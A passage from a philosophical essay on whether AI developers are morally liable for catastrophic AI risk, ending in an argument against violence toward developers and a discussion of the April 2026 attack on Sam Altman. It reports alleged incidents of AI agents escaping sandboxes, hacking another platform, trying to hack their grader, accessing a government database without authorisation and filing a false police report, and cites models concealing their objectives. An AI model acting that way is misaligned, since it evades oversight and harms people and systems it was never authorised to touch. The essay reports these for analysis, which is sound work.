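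Trusilo and Danks illustrate unforeseeable harm with a machine that kills a random person if somebody happens to take ten breaths in exactly 50.17 seconds. The person breathing is like the homeowner with the light switch. But someone who throws a rock at another person's head cannot escape responsibility by refusing to think about where it will land. Trusilo and Danks conclude that developers can reduce their responsibility by testing what their models can do, watermarking them, and monitoring how people use them. This conclusion concerns what developers ought to do and does not address what anyone may do to them.

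### What developers can foresee

The careful driver knows that cars sometimes fail, but she would be astonished to learn that tonight's trip will kill someone. Developers could not be astonished in the same way if their AI systems killed people. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay by the chief executive of one frontier developer, lists losing control of AI systems among the technology's serious risks. The chief executive worries that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, could take over the entire internet.

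Companies also put such warnings in legal documents. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that one developer told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The developer added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. According to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*, a senior safety researcher in the industry put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent, but thought the risk from current models was low.

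Outside experts are worried too. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three anonymous rounds, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. The experts thought that if organisations and governments carried on as they were, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each had more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. On average, they put the chance for AI with dangerous capabilities at 21.5 percent.

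But a catastrophe in this survey meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. Road traffic kills more than a million people a year, so such a catastrophe could fall far short of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 percent. Other experts have been more pessimistic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences, in which 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task.

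Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, a lawsuit against five developers, alleges that in July 2026 hundreds of agents escaped from supposedly protected environments inside one company, reached the open internet and hacked another company's platform. The developer allegedly found out only days later. The complaint also describes incidents that year in which one AI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and another submitted a false report to an American police department.

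These are allegations, although the plaintiffs cite press reports for several of them. The chief executive's essay gives a similar account of the July incident, in which the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. The essay also notes that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. The incidents make further losses of control foreseeable, but are only indirect evidence about mass death.

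Burri's different readings of "foreseeable" separated the driver from the homeowner only with difficulty, but they give a clearer answer for developers. A harm that a developer thinks has a 10 percent chance of happening would not come as a surprise, and developers accept that they must take precautions such as testing. Lazar's complaint that the driver merely had bizarre bad luck would not help a developer, because the odds are so different. In Frowe's example, an afternoon's drive has a one in 100,000 chance of threatening a pedestrian's life, and 10 percent is ten thousand times higher.

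That comparison is unfair to individual developers, because the 10 percent figure covers everything the industry might do over ten years, while Frowe's figure covers one person's trip to the cinema. A researcher who spends the day improving a model's arithmetic can foresee that the industry may cause a disaster, but can hardly foresee that this work will contribute to it.

### Who takes the risk and who benefits

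Quong permits careful driving partly because its risks do not fall disproportionately on some groups. The risk of extinction meets the same condition, because extinction would kill everyone. Lesser harms are less evenly spread. Saeri and colleagues found that experts considered users and the general public most vulnerable to AI risks, but held developers and governments most responsible for dealing with them. Pedestrians can keep away from busy roads, but no one can avoid the risk of extinction, and a farmer who has never used a computer is in as much danger as a programmer.

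Quong considers how important a harmful activity is, how much people would lose by giving it up, and whether the risk-taker and the potential victim each had a chance to avoid the situation when he decides whether we can reasonably demand that people give it up. Building AI may be extremely important, but most AI researchers could find other well-paid work, while their potential victims have nowhere to go to escape the risk.

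It is harder to assess whether everyone benefits enough to justify the risk, because that depends on forecasts nobody can check yet. The chief executive predicts in an essay that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If it does, people who never use AI would benefit from it, much as people without cars benefit from deliveries. But we already enjoy the benefits of driving, while many of the benefits of frontier AI are predictions by people who sell it. The chief executive's company also told investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth in ways that harm society.

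The comparison with driving is strongest on Quong's condition that the harms be side effects. Developers don't seek a catastrophe as an end or a means, and they would be glad if the risk disappeared. When criminals misuse a model, the developer is in roughly the position of Lazar's gunsmith. A developer or government that built AI to dominate its rivals would not meet this condition, because harming them would be part of its plan.

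### Whether developers could bear the costs

Frowe thinks people may impose risks on others for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear the foreseeable costs. Developers could bear the costs of many of the harms AI might cause. An essay in Noema argues that the law should make AI companies pay for the harm they cause. It says they are currently liable, in general, only if they neglected a well-established precaution that would have prevented the harm. A stricter rule could make them compensate people whose medical records an AI agent had exposed, just as Bobby pays for Alice's fence.

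The costs of larger disasters might exceed what anyone could pay. Nolan quotes the developer's warning that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may be able to cover a catastrophic incident. Frowe allows risk-takers to pool their costs through insurance, and she requires only that enough victims can recover, not that all of them do. If a disaster bankrupted every insurer, probably too few victims could recover to meet that requirement.

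Frowe's rule requires people who take risks to spare others the resulting losses. Developers who caused human extinction would certainly fail to meet it, because nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. The developers would die too, which is in one respect fairer than driving, where the car protects the driver but not the pedestrian. But their deaths would not reduce anyone else's losses, so they would not satisfy the rule.

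McMahan's argument from fairness also fails here, because it is about which of two people should bear a harm, and extinction would harm both. Fairness could favour making developers bear a harm only if that would spare other people the same harm, and harming a developer would not shift the catastrophe from everyone else to him.

### How the results differ from the driver's case

On Quong's account, the careful driver is not liable because careful driving is a permissible practice. If building frontier AI is relevantly similar, careful developers are not liable either. But building frontier AI may be more like keeping tigers, an abnormally risky activity that Quong thinks may be permissible only if people can share the resulting burdens fairly. Nobody could share out the burden of extinction. So if the comparison with tigers holds, building frontier AI might be permissible only if the rest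 of humanity had no right against it, and a developer could be liable to defensive harm even though the careful driver is not.

Defensive harm does not have to be violent, and a person can be liable to a small harm without being liable to be killed. The plaintiffs in the lawsuit are asking for an injunction, a court order that would restrict what the companies may do.

On Frowe's account, the driver may drive but is liable if her car goes out of control. Developers who take risks for their own benefit may be acting impermissibly from the start, since they could never bear the full harm of extinction themselves. But it doesn't follow that they are liable to be killed, because Frowe thinks liability requires that force against them would prevent an unjust harm that will otherwise happen. Nobody knows that AI will cause extinction, and attacking a developer would not prevent it.

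Frowe concentrates on risks that people take for their own benefit, but developers have mixed motives. Some want to cure diseases and also own valuable shares. She does not limit her rule to self-interested risks or extend it to every risk, so it is unclear how far it applies to developers. Her suggested exception for paramedics would not cover them, since nobody has appointed AI companies to carry out shared moral duties.

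Bowen (2025), in *In defense of no one*, argues that people become liable only by acting in ways that are impermissible all things considered. On this view, AI developers' liability would depend on whether they should be building frontier AI at all, and people who have thought about that for years still disagree.

### Whom a low threshold would reach

Suppose an AI company has 50 million subscribers who each pay $20 a month. One is a teacher who uses its chatbot to plan lessons and has read about the risks in the newspaper. Her $240 a year is one fifty-millionth of the company's $12 billion subscription income. If she cancelled, the company would still train its next model on the same day and the same chips. Years later, one of the company's models escapes control and kills people.

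The teacher is a responsible agent who freely chose to pay for AI, her money contributed to the threat, and she could have foreseen the danger. If agent-responsibility is enough for liability, as McMahan says it is for the careful driver, it is hard to see why she should be exempt. More than a billion people use AI, and many of them pay for it. A threshold that makes every paying user liable to be killed is surely too low.

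The threshold would also include the people between her and the model. An engineer at a chip manufacturer contributes more than she does, but the manufacturer could replace him. Investors contribute money, and they can hardly claim they weren't warned about the risk. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counts 93 pages of risk factors in a 335-page filing. Most awkwardly, the threshold would include researchers who joined a company to make its models safer, because their work helps the company build and sell them.

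McMahan could treat the teacher as he treats taxpayers and say that her conduct is justified, because her lessons are worthwhile and cancelling would not reduce the danger. That is plausible, but an engineer or researcher whose employer would quickly replace them can make a similar argument. If being replaceable justifies a contribution, it exempts nearly everyone in the industry, as well as the cooks on Lazar's aircraft carrier.

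McMahan relies on proportionality to protect people who bear little responsibility, but it protects the teacher less when the possible harm is very large. Bazargan thinks a lorry driver who is 5 percent responsible for a threat to twenty people is as liable as someone fully responsible for one death. By the same arithmetic, someone with one eight-billionth of the responsibility for a threat to eight billion people is just as liable. The teacher's share of the company's subscription income is 160 times that fraction. On this calculation, even the smallest share of responsibility is enough for liability if the possible harm is large enough.

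Bazargan can avoid this absurd result because he thinks people who act separately may be responsible only for their own contributions, and the teacher's contribution makes no difference. His reply works less well for people who act together, such as a company's staff, and it would be just as absurd to say that the company's bookkeeper was liable to be killed. Multiplying a tiny share of responsibility by an enormous harm is evidently a poor way to decide who is liable.

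### What a six-week delay shows about replaceability

There is some evidence about how much difference one company makes. In November 2026, one frontier developer announced that it had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast quantity of data. The company called the delay substantial because American competitors are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted by StanislavKrym 2026 on the forum LessWrong).

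Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, about 5 to 7 percent of the six weeks. If a leading company can stop pretraining for six weeks with so little effect, an individual employee or subscriber presumably makes almost no difference.

The estimate is only partial evidence that companies are replaceable. The company delayed one stage of training and continued the rest of its research, so the estimate doesn't show what would happen if the company closed. The estimate also comes from a model, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low.

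Rules would have a considerably larger effect. Lifland also considered a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before anyone could use a new model to help develop later ones. On generous assumptions about when it began and how widely it applied, this would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all office work by three and a half to five months. Contributions can therefore have a large combined effect even when each makes almost no difference.

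Philosophers disagree about how this affects liability. If people are responsible only for the difference they make, then perhaps nobody in a close race is responsible for a catastrophe that they all bring about. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* describes worried developers as stuck in a collective action problem. It reports that the head of one company takes part because he believes superintelligence would arrive without him, a reason each of his competitors could also give.

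Other philosophers think a contribution can count even if it changes nothing, and Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, argues that people can be liable without being causally responsible for the threat. On that view, people can't escape liability by showing that someone else would have taken their place. But the view also makes a low threshold for liability harder to defend, because it might then include people whose support for AI had no effect.

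### Whom a high threshold would excuse

Under a high threshold, people are liable only if they are to blame, or close to it. Most people who contribute to frontier AI have at least one of two excuses.

The simpler excuse is that experts disagree. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) say in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that there is no scientific consensus on the probability that AI will cause human extinction, and that most experts who warn about it do not claim the probability is high. An engineer who has read the arguments and concluded that the risk is negligible may be wrong, but is not obviously unreasonable. Bazargan holds that people are only minimally responsible if they justifiably but mistakenly believe that a risky activity will do no wrongful harm. Users, investors and suppliers have an even better excuse, since they know less and can reasonably expect developers and regulators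 to deal with the danger.

This excuse is stronger in one way than the deceived soldier's, because his government knows the truth and hides it from him, whereas nobody knows how dangerous future AI systems will be.

But disagreement among experts doesn't excuse people who themselves think the risk is high. Someone who believes there is a 10 percent chance a gun is loaded can't justify firing it at a stranger by pointing out that others think it's empty. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction above 10 percent needs a different excuse, and the usual one is that careful developers make the world safer.

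The November essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by the same chief executive, sets out this view. It argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build AI, so building it is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Several companies and countries can build powerful AI, so one company cannot remove the risk by staying out. A careful company, however, can put pressure on its competitors by developing safeguards that they copy and by attracting talented staff who prefer responsible employers. The author believes that the company can thereby make the overall risk lower than if it did not exist. The essay concedes that a leading company also speeds up the whole field, and says that the company would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

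If this belief is true, careful developers may not be responsible for any objectively unjustified threat. They would resemble McMahan's pilot, who keeps his right to life even though his justified bombing foreseeably kills some innocent people. If the belief is false but reasonable, developers are agent-responsible, but they are not liable if the threshold of responsibility for liability is high. If they hold the belief only because it is profitable, they may be culpable.

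Critics think the belief is false. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement. Häggström (2026), in the newsletter *Crunch Time for Humanity*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. McMahan's careful driver is blameless, but a driver in that fog ought to stop. Häggström thinks the industry is proposing to slow down only slightly.

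A defender of the company could answer that its car is one of several and that the others would keep going if it stopped, which the metaphor leaves out. But this belief is convenient for people who earn a great deal by continuing, and City AM reports that another safety researcher gave commercial pressure as one reason companies press ahead.

Lazar doubts that an average nineteen-year-old soldier can investigate his cause as strenuously as McMahan demands, but we can ask more of AI researchers, who are highly educated and see much of the evidence before anyone else does. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people, 267 of them anonymously, had signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a public statement by employees of frontier AI companies. As thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* explains, the statement calls for the ability to control the pace of development. The signatories cannot claim that they never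 considered the danger, but they are also trying to reduce it.

A high threshold of responsibility would therefore excuse most of the industry. It might not excuse someone who deliberately hid evidence that a model was dangerous, or who skipped a safety test knowing it was needed. Outsiders could seldom tell who had done this, just as combatants cannot tell which enemy soldiers are culpable. But regulators and courts, unlike combatants, can demand documents and hear a defence.

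### Where the comparison with soldiers fails

The two halves of Lazar's dilemma are equally uncomfortable in war. Under a high threshold, a country may have to surrender because it is not permitted to kill deceived conscripts who invade it. In the case of AI, the low threshold is absurd, but the high one is easy to accept because a society can protect itself without killing AI researchers. Governments can regulate companies, require waiting periods or ban certain kinds of development, and Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction. The AI case is therefore a good reason to reject a low threshold, but it doesn't solve the problem for a country that can defend itself only by killing.

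Soldiers also intend to kill the people they fight, whereas AI developers do not intend anyone to die. Because of this intention, Quong thinks deceived soldiers treat their victims as having no right to life, however good the soldiers' evidence is. An invading army is also already shooting, but an AI catastrophe would depend on systems that do not exist yet and on decisions that other people have not yet made.

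Unlike an army, which threatens the other side, AI developers would be among the victims of the disaster they risk, along with their families and customers, and they have no other side to defeat. Nothing like a uniform distinguishes the people who increase the danger from those who reduce it. They often work in the same building, and a technique for understanding a model may help both to control it and to make a more powerful one.

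Duress excuses many of the soldiers in Lazar's argument, but it excuses hardly anyone who builds AI. Iraqi conscripts faced execution if they deserted, whereas an AI researcher who has doubts can resign and will probably have another job within weeks. The case for excusing developers therefore depends almost entirely on what they reasonably believe.

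## Why responsibility for AI risk does not justify violence

People who warn that AI could kill everyone often hear that, if they really believed this, they would approve of violence against its developers. Some critics conclude that the warnings are insincere, and others that the belief must be false because its implications would be so terrible. But the danger of a technology does not depend on how someone might respond to it.

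The theory of liability seems to support the critics' inference:

1. AI developers are morally responsible for a risk that everyone will die.
2. People who are morally responsible for an unjustified lethal threat are liable to be killed.
3. Hardly any harm is disproportionate if it saves everyone.
4. Violence against AI developers is therefore permissible.

This argument fails even if the risk is high, nobody ought to be building frontier AI, and the liability threshold is as low as the one McMahan applies to the careful driver. Responsibility is only one of his conditions for liability. There must also be an actual threat, and killing the responsible person must be necessary to avert it.

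### Forecasts and threats

The careful driver imposes a small risk as soon as she leaves home, but McMahan says only that the pedestrian may defend himself once her car is about to hit him, not that pedestrians may attack every driver who passes. AI developers may impose a much larger risk, but no AI system is now about to kill everyone. Whether one ever does depends on what people build and which safeguards work, and experts disagree about how likely it is.

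In *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, McMahan considers when a future danger can make someone liable. He calls force against an imminent attack pre-emptive and force against a more distant one preventive. In one example, a five-year-old boy has a rare combination of genes that gives anyone who has it a more than 99 percent chance of becoming a serial killer. McMahan thinks that locking the boy up for life to protect others might be permissible but would wrong him, because he has done nothing to make himself liable, and even a nearly certain forecast that he will kill is not enough for liability.

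Developers, unlike the boy, have done something. A closer comparison is McMahan's example of a man who will soon be temporarily paralysed by an illness, and whose enemy has told him he will kill him once he is helpless. The police think the man is deluded, and only one hospital can keep him alive. McMahan believes the man is permitted to kill his enemy first, even if the enemy has so far only formed the intention to kill him, because that intention already puts the man at much greater risk.

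Developers may also have put everyone at greater risk. But the enemy intends to kill, the man is certain that the enemy isn't bluffing, and the enemy's death would end the danger. None of this is true of a developer. McMahan himself concludes that outside such examples the evidence is almost never good enough to justify preventive force. He thinks the actions of large groups are especially hard to predict, and suggests checking how many of last year's newspaper predictions about governments came true.

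### Whether violence could be necessary or effective

The law does not let individuals use force against distant threats, and McMahan explains that this is partly because the police and courts are supposed to make such force unnecessary. His example of the paralysed man works only because he stipulates that they have failed.

People who worry about AI still have lawful ways to act. As of 2026, plaintiffs have asked a court to restrict five developers, legislators are considering limits on AI, and governments are holding talks about it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments ban it, says he told supporters of a proposed American ban on new data centres that an AI could kill people just as easily from a data centre abroad. They later added limits on chip exports.

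These efforts may fail, and some of Yudkowsky's readers asked what people should do if governments refuse to act. But the failure of lawful methods would not make violence necessary in the theory's sense, because harming someone can be necessary to avert a threat only if it would avert it.

Yudkowsky argues that violence against AI developers would not reduce the danger from AI. However certain parents are that their child has terminal cancer, he says, killing puppies will not cure the child. Some readers found the comparison unfair because developers contribute to AI risk, whereas puppies don't cause cancer. But harming a contributor is defensive only if it reduces the danger, and other people would continue the work. Yudkowsky adds that stopping 5 percent of AI research would only slightly delay the same outcome, not save 5 percent of humanity.

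Violence could also make a catastrophe more likely. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy*, an essay written before the April 2026 attack, predicts that frightened executives would speed up their work and that companies would cancel outside audits and treat internal critics as security risks. It also predicts that the Chinese government would refuse to deal with a movement associated with violence, which could end the chance of an international agreement.

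The essay offers no data for these predictions, and one reader replied that violent environmentalists seem to have done little harm to mainstream campaigners. Yudkowsky says peaceful movements succeed more often than violent ones, but much of the best-known research is about campaigns for independence or regime change. The evidence is therefore incomplete, but anyone who wants to justify killing has to show that it would avert the threat, and nobody has shown this.

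Even with eight billion lives at stake, a minute chance of success is not enough to justify violence. An act that might slightly reduce the risk of extinction might also slightly increase it, and the predictions above suggest that an increase is more likely. As *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* points out, even someone who thinks extinction is 98 percent likely has good reason not to raise the probability to 99 percent. And if multiplying a minute probability by an enormous harm could justify killing, anyone who feared some catastrophe would be permitted to kill almost anyone connected with it.

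### Innocent people and private judgement

An attack on a developer also endangers people who are not liable under any theory of liability, such as family members, neighbours, guards and firefighters. A company's offices contain cleaners and visitors, as well as researchers who are trying to make AI safer. McMahan finds a similar problem in preventive war. The leaders who plan an aggressive war are usually out of reach, so a preventive attack hits soldiers who may know nothing about the plan.

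Individuals are also poor judges of when preventive violence is justified. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly on the basis of its government's false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. If a government with large intelligence agencies can be wrong about whether weapons exist, a person acting alone can hardly rely on their own forecast about AI systems that nobody has built.

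McMahan also objects that the American government's reasons for that war, applied consistently, would have allowed other countries to attack the United States. The same objection applies to justifying private violence over AI. Some people believe that slowing AI down will cause millions of deaths by delaying cures for disease. If a sincere fear of mass death justified violence, they would be justified in attacking the people who campaign for a pause.

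### The timing problem

Before a dangerous AI system exists, nobody can show that a particular developer is responsible for an actual lethal threat. Once such a system exists and has escaped control, harming its developers would not stop it. In the case of the careful driver, by contrast, destroying her car stops the threat to the pedestrian.

Perhaps there could be a moment in between, when a company has built a clearly dangerous system but has not yet released it. Only the company's employees would then have the evidence, and they could refuse to continue, shut the system down or alert the authorities. Yudkowsky doubts that there would be any clear warning, since a superhuman AI might conceal its plans until it was too late to stop it. The moment would then pass unnoticed. If the danger instead becomes visible gradually, governments will have time to act.

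The timing problem does not prevent governments from regulating AI before anyone has proved that it is lethal, because regulation does not require anyone to be liable to be killed. A state can set speed limits without first showing that a particular driver is about to hit someone.

### Soldiers who have not yet acted

One verdict that Lazar criticises may seem to undermine this argument. McMahan allows a country to strike first at soldiers who know nothing of their government's secret plan to attack it. Developers know much more about the risks of AI than those soldiers know about the coming war, so developers might seem to be liable too.

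In his earlier discussion of preventive war, McMahan explains how such soldiers might be liable. By enlisting, they committed to obeying orders, including orders to take part in an unjust attack. Once their government starts planning one, their enlistment contributes substantially to a real threat. He finds this view plausible but does not fully endorse it. He thinks conscripts who know nothing of the plan bear very little responsibility, and soldiers who will have left the army before the attack bear none. He concludes that preventive war is hardly ever justified in practice.

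Greater knowledge may make developers more responsible than these soldiers, but their case lacks other conditions that hold in McMahan's example. There, a government has decided to attack, its army is the means of attack, and destroying the army would prevent it. The example also stipulates that the threatened country has no other way to save itself. No AI company has decided to kill anyone, and AI researchers have not promised to release a system they know to be lethal.

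### Whether other accounts are more permissive

Frowe holds that a person can be liable to harm that would achieve nothing, but that inflicting it would still be impermissible because it is unnecessary. Quong's account might make some developers liable to defensive harm, but an attack that averts no threat is not defensive. Thomson's account covers only people who are about to kill someone, which developers are not. Lang's account also requires a threat to defend against.

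Under Ferzan's culpability account, an attacker's sincere belief that only violence could save humanity would not justify the attack. Ferzan gives latitude to the beliefs of defenders whom a culpable aggressor has forced to decide quickly, not to those of someone who spends weeks planning an attack over a forecast. The attacker's belief also cannot make a developer a culpable aggressor.

A lesser-evil justification does not require the victim to be liable, but it does require that the harm avert a greater one. Harming a developer averts no greater harm, despite the enormous stakes, so neither Bazargan's hybrid view nor Lazar's appeal to duties of protection could justify it.

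### Private violence and state enforcement

Yudkowsky wants governments to ban the development of superintelligent AI everywhere, and he accepts that they might have to use force to uphold the ban. Critics have asked how this differs from supporting private attacks. He answered in 2026 that lawful force should be predictable and avoidable. In a well-run state, people can learn the rules, obey them and expect to be left alone. Violence by individuals has no such rules, so nobody can know how to avoid it.

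He also thinks only law could work, because a ban has to apply in every country. His organisation has published a draft treaty under which governments would gather the specialised chips needed for the largest AI systems into a limited number of internationally supervised data centres. If a country built an unsupervised data centre and diplomacy failed, other states would be prepared to destroy the data centre with a conventional air strike.

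Some readers objected that this distinction is not really between states and individuals. Governments can use force arbitrarily, and in the English Civil War Parliament claimed to be upholding rules that the king had broken. This is a fair objection to the claim that state violence is always lawful, but it does not justify violence by a lone attacker, who has no public rules, no authority to enforce them and no court to correct mistakes.

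Predictable force can also be unjust, as Yudkowsky acknowledges. Technicians and guards at a forbidden data centre might keep their right to life, and a strike on a nuclear-armed country could start a war. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but his doubt alone would not justify a government in taking that risk.

A possible precedent is Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi nuclear reactor. McMahan thinks there is a very strong case that the strike was legitimate, although it was illegal. Israel had reason to fear a nuclear attack, and bombing the reactor once it was running would have released radioactive material. McMahan also relies on the claim that there were no casualties, but the strike killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer, so the case is harder than he supposed. At most, it suggests that a state may sometimes destroy a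 dangerous facility before it is ready for use. It does not support killing researchers or attacks by private individuals.

Other readers worried that arguing mainly that violence is ineffective makes murder sound like a tactical error. Lazar makes a similar complaint about McMahan's claim that attacks on civilians rarely work. Yudkowsky says violence would be unacceptable even if it were practical, and he has long argued that people should not trust themselves to decide when good ends justify terrible means. People who are not liable also keep their right to life even if killing them would be useful.

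### The attack of April 2026

On 10 April 2026, someone attacked the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged a 20-year-old man with attempted murder and other state crimes (Bloomberg, *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman*, 2026), and he also faces federal charges (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). He pleaded not guilty. ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported in July that a judge had set a preliminary hearing for 19 August and that the man's lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis.

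Prominent AI safety advocates condemned the attack. Yudkowsky wrote that Altman should have nothing to fear except the laws that apply to everyone, and that saving everyone includes saving him. Another advocate said he had called AI companies' security teams the year before, when a former leader of an activist group disappeared after hinting at violence.

Some critics blamed the attack on warnings about extinction. Altman, quoted in Local News Matters, accepted that much criticism of AI comes from "sincere concern about the incredibly high stakes", but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". Yudkowsky agreed that movement leaders should urge their followers to be peaceful, but argued that society cannot stop discussing a serious danger just because an unstable person might react violently. He also criticised some supporters of faster AI development for taunting worried people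 for not using violence. He thought they did this because they expected any violence to help their own side.
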